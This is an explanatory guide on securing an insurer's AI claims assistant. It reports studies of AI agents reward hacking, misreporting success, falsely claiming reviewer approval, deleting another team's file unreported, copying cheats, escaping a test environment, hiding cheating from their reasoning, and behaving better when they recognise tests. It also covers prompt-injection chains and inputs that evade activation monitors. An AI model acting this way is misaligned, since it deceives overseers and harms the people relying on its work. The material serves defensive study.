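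Anthropic tested the cause more directly in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least part of its good behaviour in tests depended on those patterns. A good test score may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use, by an amount that's hard to estimate from outside.

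The model could easily recognise the insurer's emails as tests if every customer lives at 1 Test Street and has one short claim with no attachments, because real files look nothing like that. The data scientists could start from real correspondence, replace the personal details with realistic ones, and run it through the same application and tools that handlers use. Security staff can then compare the tool calls in the tests with those in the live logs. If the assistant opens two files per request in testing and nine in use, the tests don't reproduce some part of real use, whether or not the model recognised them as tests.

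### Misbehaviour with no attacker

Suppose the insurer requires the assistant to read the adjuster's report before it marks a claim as ready for payment. The software enforces this by checking for a tick in the "report reviewed" box. If the assistant has trouble opening the report, it could tick the box anyway. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent meets the measure of success without doing the work. Nobody has attacked the system, and the log shows a correctly completed claim.

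The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat like this on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

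| Model or group | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top models are less certain than they look. Allowing for error, Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for error to explain, so the choice of model clearly matters. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A model with a low cheating rate isn't necessarily safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's separate test of indirect prompt injection. An insurer that looked only at cheating rates could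 choose a model that is easier to attack.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no instruction about cheating, and in 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more under the added instructions. The methods also changed, from searching the web for the answer to probing the systems that ran the test, which a security team that blocked only web searches would have missed.

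Cyber tasks may encourage rule-breaking because they require looking for ways around barriers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, which are better evidence about everyday work, at least for programmers. In about 2% of sessions the agent severely misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it severely evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved a change. If the rate were similar at an insurer that handled 1,000 claims a week, about 20 of them would be falsely reported as successes.

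### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up cheating from other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents working on programming problems. One of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code and accept the failure. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

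When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted in that record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

A single sentence in the instructions could have a large effect even without a teammate's example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Only 4 of 68 did when the instructions omitted that sentence and the record was empty. Many developers would write such a sentence without considering its effect. At the insurer, it might read "claims with all boxes ticked go to payment".

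Cheating spread among the agents even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 copied the approach. One likely reason is that the record still contained code that passed the test, which no honest solution could do. After an honest agent warned against the cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no approval of it, compared with 82% if the record showed it had been accepted.

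Models differed here too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a separate study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. So even if one model resists copying cheats, others from the same company may not.

The habit carried over to new problems mainly within one conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting each claim in a new context would therefore be a simple precaution for the insurer. It should also remove rejected work from any store that agents can search, because they can still read the method in work labelled as rejected.

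Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less artificial case from Google DeepMind, in which a group of agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven claim became trivially true, while the theorem's text stayed the same. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good technique found the fraudulent proofs, and the group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

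Agents have also broken rules together on the public internet. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have mostly encouraged agents that were already misbehaving, so the incident isn't necessarily a larger version of Vaid's result.

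Testing one agent alone would miss all of this. If the insurer adds a second agent, it needs to test both together, with a shared record that contains some bad work.

### How far to trust a model's explanation

A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was there, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

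They also trained models in settings where a scoring flaw gave points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning.

The hints resemble the false claims an attacker might put in an email. If a customer's email misstated the policy limit and the assistant used that figure, its reasoning might never mention the email. An analyst who searched the reasoning for signs of an attack could find none.

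Written reasoning is more useful when a task is too hard to do without it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing if they needed to write out the steps. Chen and colleagues' figures come from multiple-choice questions with hints, which need few steps, so they may be too pessimistic for a long investigation.

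However, models now need to write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakens the best argument for relying on the written reasoning of the most capable models.

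Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer who trains a model to produce clean reasoning may therefore remove the evidence that a customer's security team hopes to read.

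Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is no more reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

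*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the newest tests, all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyber evaluations in which nobody prompted the models to cheat. AISI counted as cheating any action that broke the stated rules or went outside the permitted scope. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases, so the resulting rates are lower bounds.

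Reasoning can still be worth keeping. In one of Zhang's real sessions, an agent deleted a failing test that it was supposed to convert. It recorded the deletion in its reasoning, but told the user in its summary that it had converted the tests. A developer who logged only the summary would have lost the evidence. Analysts should treat suspicious reasoning as a lead, and give much less weight to an innocent explanation.

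Changing the input and running the model again gives stronger evidence. For the letter about the wrist, the data scientists could make 100 drafts from the saved context and 100 more with one sentence of the customer's email removed. If the assistant searches the neighbour's claim in 40 of the first set and none of the second, that sentence almost certainly prompted the search, even if the model gives a different explanation. Vaid likewise gave more weight to the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat than to the agents' own explanations, which often cited the cheat's acceptance as the reason for copying it.

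### Detecting drift from a model's activations

A model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one layer to the next. Activations can contain information that never appears in the model's written output. Reading them is part of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

*Get my drift? Catching LLM Task Drift with Activation Deltas* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to detect prompt injection from a model's activations. In the claims assistant, this method would record the activations after the handler's request and again after the customer's email enters the context, then subtract the first set from the second. A simple classifier, trained on clean and injected text, is used to predict from the difference whether the model has drifted from its task. The classifier scored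 at least 0.99, where 1 is perfect, including on types of attack it had not seen in training.

The method doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it could raise an alarm before the assistant calls a tool. But it checks for a change of task, so it could easily miss an email that misstates the policy limit without changing the task.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors that monitor a model's activations. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) searched for inputs that produced harmful behaviour while keeping the activations looking normal. Against detectors of harmful requests, these inputs often cut the share caught from 100% to zero. Such a search generally requires copies of the model and the detector, or close substitutes. An ordinary customer is unlikely to have either, but a criminal group targeting a popular open model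 might.

Researchers also have to interpret activations carefully. Vaid trained a probe on a small Llama model's activations to recognise a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (having explicit permission), agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing an unlabelled one. This fits the idea that acceptance works like permission, but the margins of error overlap, and most of Vaid's behavioural results came from a different model.

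### Reading single neurons

A detector can show that something has changed without showing what. Researchers look for an explanation in smaller parts of the model, including its neurons. A neuron is a small unit that computes a number from its input. That number sets how strongly the neuron adds a fixed pattern to the information passing through the model.

For years, most researchers thought that studying single neurons was a poor way to explain a model's behaviour. For example, one neuron in an early image-recognition model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own will represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained second models to separate the concepts, and studied the separated concepts instead of the neurons.

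In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata re-examined the early image model and concluded that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

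Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different route in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospels, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

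Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests whether this is useful for safety work. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The insurer could in principle make the same comparison after fine-tuning on its letters, which would be a more promising way to look for a backdoor than guessing triggers.

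In the same paper, most of the "unlearning" methods tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The experiments were about hacking knowledge, so the result may not apply to personal data. Even so, the insurer shouldn't assume that such a method has removed a customer's letter from its model just because the model stops repeating it.

Other researchers doubt that the neuron findings make models much easier to understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

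A model's behaviour is hard to predict and explain partly because of the model's scale. In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each token and switched off the rest. With about 8% of neurons left on in the parts of the model they tested, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest.

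Even if each neuron is readable, the whole calculation is too large for a person to follow. A letter contains hundreds of tokens, and the model uses thousands of neurons for each one. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are also spread across many neurons. An analyst might learn that neurons related to injuries were active when the assistant wrote about the kitchen. That would be a useful clue, but it wouldn't explain why the model mentioned the wrist in one draft and left it out of the next.

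### Who can look inside the model

An organisation that rents a model normally receives its output, sometimes with token probabilities and a summary of its reasoning, but not its activations or parameters. The provider can monitor these, and Lindsey describes Anthropic's growing effort to do so, including investigations of incidents involving its own models. The customer has to rely on what the provider chooses to check and report.

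An organisation that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can inspect everything except, usually, the original training data. Most of the neuron research uses such models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs, though much of the work probably transfers.

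The insurer therefore has to choose between an open-weight model that it can inspect and a closed one that is less likely to cheat. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, far more than the best closed models. Few insurers employ anyone who could interpret a model's neurons, so for most of them the model that cheats less is probably the more sensible purchase.

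A compromise is to also pass each incoming email through a small open-weight model and run a drift detector on that model's activations. The detector would catch text that diverts the small model, which may not be the text that diverts the rented one. Security staff would need to protect the small model as carefully as they protect the assistant, because both would read the same medical reports.

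Before signing a contract, the insurer can also ask its provider whether it monitors activations and whether it would investigate a fault that a customer reports. An investigator needs the exact context to rerun the model and examine its activations. If the provider keeps no prompts, as the insurer may well have requested for privacy, the only copy of that context will be in the insurer's own logs.

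## How security and data science teams map a deployment together

Neither team could tell the insurer's director whether an outsider could get another customer's medical report out of the claims assistant. Together, they can tell the director that a stranger's email can reach every medical report, and that nobody has tested how the model responds to a hostile email.

The teams can collect such facts in a map of the deployment, a table with one row for each input that can influence the model. They can build it in eight steps:

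1. List the models, the data and the tools.
2. Draw how data flows between them.
3. Mark who can write to each input.
4. Mark what data the model can then reach and what actions it can take.
5. State what the model should do with the input and what it must never do.
6. Attach evidence of what it actually does, or write "unknown".
7. Name an owner.
8. Decide which of the remaining risks to accept.

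The two teams will probably need help. At the insurer, a third group wrote the application around the model, including the code that runs its tool calls. That group should take part, along with a claims handler who knows how people really use the assistant.

### Listing the parts and drawing the flow

Suppose the teams begin by comparing lists. The data scientists have listed the model, the old letters they used for fine-tuning, the search index and the saved copies of every context. The security staff have listed the mailbox, the claims database, the search account and the company that runs the model. The developers then mention a small program that neither team listed, which converts attached files, such as a plumber's invoice, into text the model can read. The data scientists had considered it routine data preparation, and the security staff had never heard of it.

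The European standards body ETSI requires a list of this kind in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which tells organisations to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them. To find the connections, the teams can follow one email through the system and draw an arrow wherever text moves. The email goes from the mailbox into the context, and any attachment goes through the converter first. The context goes to the provider's computers, which return a tool call or a draft. Search results come back into the context, and a copy of everything goes into the data scientists' log.

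The drawing also shows the loop through which a false statement in an email can return later from a claim record. Two separate lists of parts would not have shown this.

### Marking who can write and what the model can reach

The person who writes an input may have no connection to the system that delivers it. Customers' emails arrive from the company's own mail server, but anyone can write one. A medical report comes from the insurer's files, but an outside doctor wrote it, and the claimant may have supplied the copy.

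The teams also need to record what each writer has the authority to ask for. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI systems for hiring, gives the example of an instruction to waive a required qualification and shortlist a candidate. The instruction is an attack if it comes from an ordinary evaluator, but a valid exception if it comes from an authenticated administrator. The wording can be identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish them.

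At the insurer, a team leader may approve a payment above the usual limit, but a handler may not. The teams should record on the map how the application checks whether a request comes from a team leader or a handler. If the model infers this from the text, they should also note that anyone can claim to be a team leader.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) advise developers to assume that a model will produce arbitrary output if it receives untrusted input, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. They work with Microsoft's AI red team, which is authorised to attack the company's own products to find weaknesses. The insurer's teams should therefore read the permissions and the code to see what the model can reach, and use that to fill in the columns for data and actions. They should use the evidence column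 to record how the model usually behaves.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since a good model will ignore many hostile emails. But the teams can look up permissions in an afternoon and be sure of the answer, whereas they can't be sure how the model will behave.

### Stating behaviour and attaching evidence

A forbidden behaviour should be specific enough for two people reading the same log to agree on whether it happened. "Handles personal data carefully" is too vague, but a program can check "Never places text from another customer's claim in the context for a letter". The teams should be equally specific about what they want the model to do, because a model that refused to write any letters would never break a prohibition.

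For each piece of evidence, the teams should record what the testers tried, how many times, on which version of the model and when. They should also note that every customer in the 500 test emails was honest. Where nobody has run a test, the teams should write "unknown". If they write "low" because nothing has gone wrong, a colleague who reads the map a year later may mistake the guess for a measurement.

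The evidence should cover accidents as well as attacks. Microsoft's red team imitates ordinary users who accidentally run into a failure. For both accidents and attacks, it records the system, the person involved, the steps they took, the weakness and the resulting harm.

### The completed map

The table shows how the map might look for the claims assistant. "Every claim" means every file the search account can open, including medical reports. "Full use of tools" means the model can search files, write a draft and change any claim record.

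| Input | Who controls it | Data in reach | Possible action | Known behaviour and evidence | Owner | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | Anyone who knows the claims address | Every claim | Full use of tools | 500 honest emails: no draft mentioned the wrong customer. Hostile emails: unknown | Head of security | A stranger reads a medical report or alters a claim. Not accepted |
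| Attached files | Anyone who knows the claims address | Whatever the converter's server can reach | Run an attacker's code before the model reads anything | Converter is three years out of date. Malicious files: unknown | Lead developer | A break-in to the claims network. Not accepted |
| Retrieved files | Adjusters, doctors and repair firms | Every claim | Full use of tools | One draft mentioned a neighbour's broken wrist, and the saved context held the neighbour's file. Rate: unknown | Lead developer | An honest handler sends out someone else's details. Not accepted |
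| Claim records | Handlers and the assistant itself | Every claim | Full use of tools in any later request | Whether false text from an email can return this way: unknown | Claims systems manager | A false entry affects a payment. Not accepted |
| Handler's request | Handlers who have logged in | Every claim | Full use of tools | 200 logged requests reviewed: no misuse found | Head of claims | A curious handler reads claims without a reason. Accepted for six months, with monthly log checks |
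| System prompt | The application's developers | Every claim | Change how the assistant treats every request | No record of past edits. Effect of the latest edit: unknown | Lead developer | An edit weakens a rule and nobody notices. Accepted for one month, until a log of edits exists |
| Old letters used for fine-tuning | Data scientists, and customers whose words the letters quote | Personal details in the letters | Repeat a detail or a turn of phrase in any draft | 14 of 100 drafts seemed to promise payment. Memorisation: unknown | Lead data scientist | A customer relies on a promise the insurer never meant to make. Not accepted |
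| Model updates | The provider | Everything in the context | Change the assistant's behaviour overnight | All tests ran before last month's update. Since then: unknown | Lead data scientist | Other rows rely on old evidence. Accepted for two weeks, while the tests run again |

The third column contains "every claim" in all five rows. Because of the shared search account, the least trusted input has the same reach as the most trusted. Restricting that account would improve every row, so it is a better first job than a fix that improves only one.

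The teams can't investigate every unknown on the map at once, so they should start with those that could change a decision. The insurer ought to restrict the search account whether 3% or 0.3% of hostile emails succeed, so it doesn't need to measure the rate first. But it can't decide whether to keep the fine-tuned model without knowing how much the model memorised.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the possible harm and working backwards through the ways someone could cause it. The teams can pick a harm, such as "a medical report reaches an outsider", and look for every row of the map that could lead to it. This keeps them from spending time on clever attacks that could do little harm. The harm depends heavily on the setting, and the red team notes that the same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

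### A risk that only one team would see

Probably only the data scientists would understand why the model promises payment. They know that the company archived letters mainly from claims it had settled. Most of the letters they used for fine-tuning therefore told a customer that money was on its way, and the model learned that this was typical of the insurer's letters. The system prompt forbids such promises but can't guarantee that it will prevent them. A security review would find nothing wrong, because nobody attacked the system and every search and login was authorized.

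Probably only the security staff would worry about the converter, because the data scientists judge it by how accurately it reads invoices, and it reads them well. Microsoft's red team found a similar weakness in an AI application that processed video using an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the service send requests to internal systems. This is called server-side request forgery, and web testers already look for it. Microsoft updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Testing the model's answers would not have revealed the flaw, because the attack didn't involve the model.

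### Where the teams talk past each other

The teams can agree on every fact in the map and still disagree about how serious it is.

Suppose the data scientists report that 97% of drafts cite the right policy clause, and the security staff ask about the other 3%. The data scientists are thinking of emails that arrive by chance, which an average describes fairly, while the security staff are thinking of someone who chooses the email and will keep sending whatever kind works. The teams can settle this by asking who chooses the input. They should judge the row by the average if honest customers choose it, and by the worst result the permissions allow if an attacker can.

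Data scientists often want to know the worst case too. When Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed practitioners for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a machine-learning engineer asked, "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?"

The teams may also classify the same failure differently. A data scientist may see the letter about the neighbour's wrist as an error to count and reduce, while a security analyst sees a vulnerability that needs a named owner and a deadline. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that model failures are hard to handle as vulnerabilities, which are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. When a prompt produces harmful content, the red team may not know how likely it is to happen again, why it happened or which other prompts would have the same effect. An analyst who follows the normal routine might therefore close the case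 after one harmless rerun.

A workable rule is to treat a failure as a vulnerability if it shows anyone data they have no right to see, or if someone could cause it on purpose and gain from it. The letter about the wrist meets the first condition, even though nobody intended it. A clumsy sentence meets neither. The promises of payment meet the second, even if they look like errors, because a customer could work out which phrases produce them and exploit them.

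The two teams can also mean different things by "fixed". Suppose the data scientists retrain the model, the share of hostile emails that succeed falls from 3% to 0.3%, and they report the problem as fixed. The security analyst takes this to mean that the attack can no longer work, as with a parameterised query, and closes the case. The teams should write "fixed" only if the harm would be impossible even when the model does what the attacker wants, for instance because the search can't open the neighbour's file. Otherwise they should write "reduced", give both rates and leave the row open.

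Reducing the risk is still worthwhile. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the goal of security work as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness.

### Choosing owners and accepting risks

Each row should have one owner with the power to change what is wrong. If the insurer made the lead data scientist responsible for the letter about the wrist, the data scientist might spend months retraining the model when the fault is in the search. The owner doesn't have to be the person who found the problem. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them.

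ETSI's standard divides responsibility among several roles, and one organisation can hold more than one. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control the permissions for the data it uses. The insurer is a system operator, and also a developer because it fine-tuned the model. Its data custodian for medical reports might be the head of the injury team, whom neither the security team nor the data science team had thought to invite.

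The division of work also needs to include the provider. *Adversarial Machine Learning* quotes a customer of a machine-learning service who expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* notes that traditional cloud services set out which security tasks belong to the provider and which to the customer. The insurer should get a similar written agreement for its model, including who tests new versions and how much notice the insurer gets of them. Under ETSI's standard, a developer must tell system operators about any threat it can't resolve, and the operators must tell users. The insurer would therefore have to warn its handlers that a draft may contain a neighbour's details, which would also give them a reason to read drafts closely.

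Whoever is accountable for the harm a risk could cause should decide whether to accept it. At the insurer, that is the head of claims or someone more senior, who would have to explain to a customer why a neighbour had read their medical report. The data scientists and security staff can supply the evidence for the decision.

Acceptance of a risk should have an end date, and some changes should end it early. ETSI requires organisations to reassess the threats whenever someone adds or updates a setting. If the insurer had done this when its developers removed the confirmation box, someone would have had to decide whether the assistant should still be able to change claim records.

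### What organisations do in practice

The most encouraging figures on security experts and developers working together come from ordinary software. In 2001, the Code Red worm exploited a one-line error in Microsoft's web server. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known security bugs. This grew into a standard process, the Security Development Lifecycle. After Microsoft introduced it, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista and by 91% between two versions of its SQL Server database, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Much else changed between those versions, so we can't tell from these figures how much the cooperation contributed.

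Kumar and colleagues wanted to extend the process to machine learning. At each of their 28 organisations, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person in charge of security. Sometimes these two were on the same team or were the same person. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on such systems. A security analyst whose daily work was phishing and malware said these attacks looked "futuristic". The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released, and the list of attacks that the researchers showed interviewees didn't include prompt injection.

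*Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports on 15 interviews with practitioners. Eight mentioned some defence against attacks on models, but they had often built it in as an ordinary part of preparing data or training, and didn't connect it with security. If the insurer's security staff ask only which security measures the model has, the answer may leave out some of these defences. It would be better to ask what the data scientists do to the data and why.

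The most detailed recent evidence comes from Microsoft's account of its own red team, which had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find the best input, and sometimes better. The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a less widely used language to discover an application's internal functions. It then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A data scientist could have stopped this at the first stage and a security engineer at the last, but each would need to know about the other stages to see why their own mattered. Few organisations have a dedicated team like Microsoft's, so the insurer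 can copy the team's methods more easily than it can match the results.

Practice elsewhere can be much less orderly. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Testing often happened just before release, when the design was hard to change. In several organisations the same people attacked the system and proposed the repairs, which can speed up repairs but leaves people checking their own work. At one social media company, four people each watched for a different set of keywords and discussed only those keywords. Another participant said that their managers "want the blue team to win", meaning the defenders, and had stopped a series of attacks that was succeeding.

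More than half of these participants had less than a year's experience, and many tested for harmful content instead of data theft, so an insurer's problems may differ. The story about the managers is still a useful warning against letting the person who accepts a risk stop the test that measures it.

According to the World Economic Forum, the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, and 40% review the tools periodically before deployment. AB magazine reports that the 2026 survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries. These figures give little information about the quality of the assessments, which could range from a month of testing to a form that the supplier fills in.

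Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) summarises a survey of 300 IT and security professionals. Security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations. When asked for their top concern, 52% of respondents chose data exposure, 12% damage to the model's integrity and 10% poisoned data. The focus on data exposure is roughly what one would expect from people whose job is to protect data. It may be reasonable, since leaks are common and costly, but these teams may need data scientists to point out the other risks. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey wasn't designed to include data scientists, who might have given a different answer about who leads.

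*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* surveyed 12 people to compare the two professions directly. Those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while the researchers found no such link for a machine-learning background. But the two results are close. If there were no real link, a result at least as strong as the survey's would turn up 3.5% of the time for security work experience and 5.6% of the time for machine-learning work experience. The researchers counted only the first as a link because the usual cut-off is 5%. With 12 people, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference, the survey can't settle whether the professions differ.

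Other recent studies interview people from only one of the two professions. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, where staff watch for attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 AI practitioners, and explains that researchers can rarely watch red teams at work because companies keep the work confidential. That confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to find out how often the two professions map a deployment together, or whether organisations where they do have fewer incidents.

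### What the published guidance adds

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that the security of machine-learning systems still depends largely on the awareness of the individuals who build them, partly because standards are inadequate. Newer guidance can help the insurer fill in its map, but each document leaves gaps.

OWASP's new Top 10 for LLM Applications is the quickest way to check whether the map has missed a type of risk. OWASP (2026) describes the list as the work of hundreds of experts, who also drew on thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Next come supplier risks, poisoned data or models, and unbounded consumption, which means uncontrolled use that can run up costs or disrupt the service. The last four are misinformation, exposure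 of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings and the stores that hold them, and careless handling of the model's output. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, describes the claims assistant well.

A high rank on OWASP's list doesn't necessarily mean that something happens often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the counts would look the same if experts overestimated the danger. The damage a single email could do is a better reason for the insurer to put injection first. Misinformation is only seventh, although OWASP counts it among the top threats by number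 of incidents. The assistant's promises of payment count as misinformation, so the insurer should rank them by its own evidence. The list also doesn't show who can write to the insurer's claim records or who should be responsible for the problem.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is more useful for working out how an attacker might use an input to cause harm. Kumar and colleagues called for such a catalogue in 2020, so that security analysts could look up attacks on models alongside ordinary ones. The training organisation EC-Council counts 16 tactics (the stages or aims of an attack), 170 techniques, 57 real cases and 35 countermeasures in the current version. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 cases and 26 countermeasures for a 2025 version.

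That version also added a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The insurer could copy these grades into its map to separate attacks that criminals use from those that have only worked in a laboratory. MITRE (2026) has begun building software that imitates attacks, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. Because ATLAS is about attackers, it offers little help when an honest handler sends out the wrong customer's details.

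ETSI's standard is most useful for filling in the ownership and access columns. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and adopted it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal and separate requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The standard requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which would rule out the insurer's search account. It also recommends that developers log changes to system prompts, which would deal with another row of the map.

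The standard has surprisingly little on prompt injection. Its introduction mentions indirect prompt injection as a risk that sets AI apart from other software, but it does not appear in any of the detailed provisions. The examples in the provision on analysing threats are data poisoning, model inversion (working out training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference. A general requirement to withstand attacks and unexpected inputs does cover injection, but a team that worked through only the named examples could finish without testing how the model handles an email containing malicious instructions.

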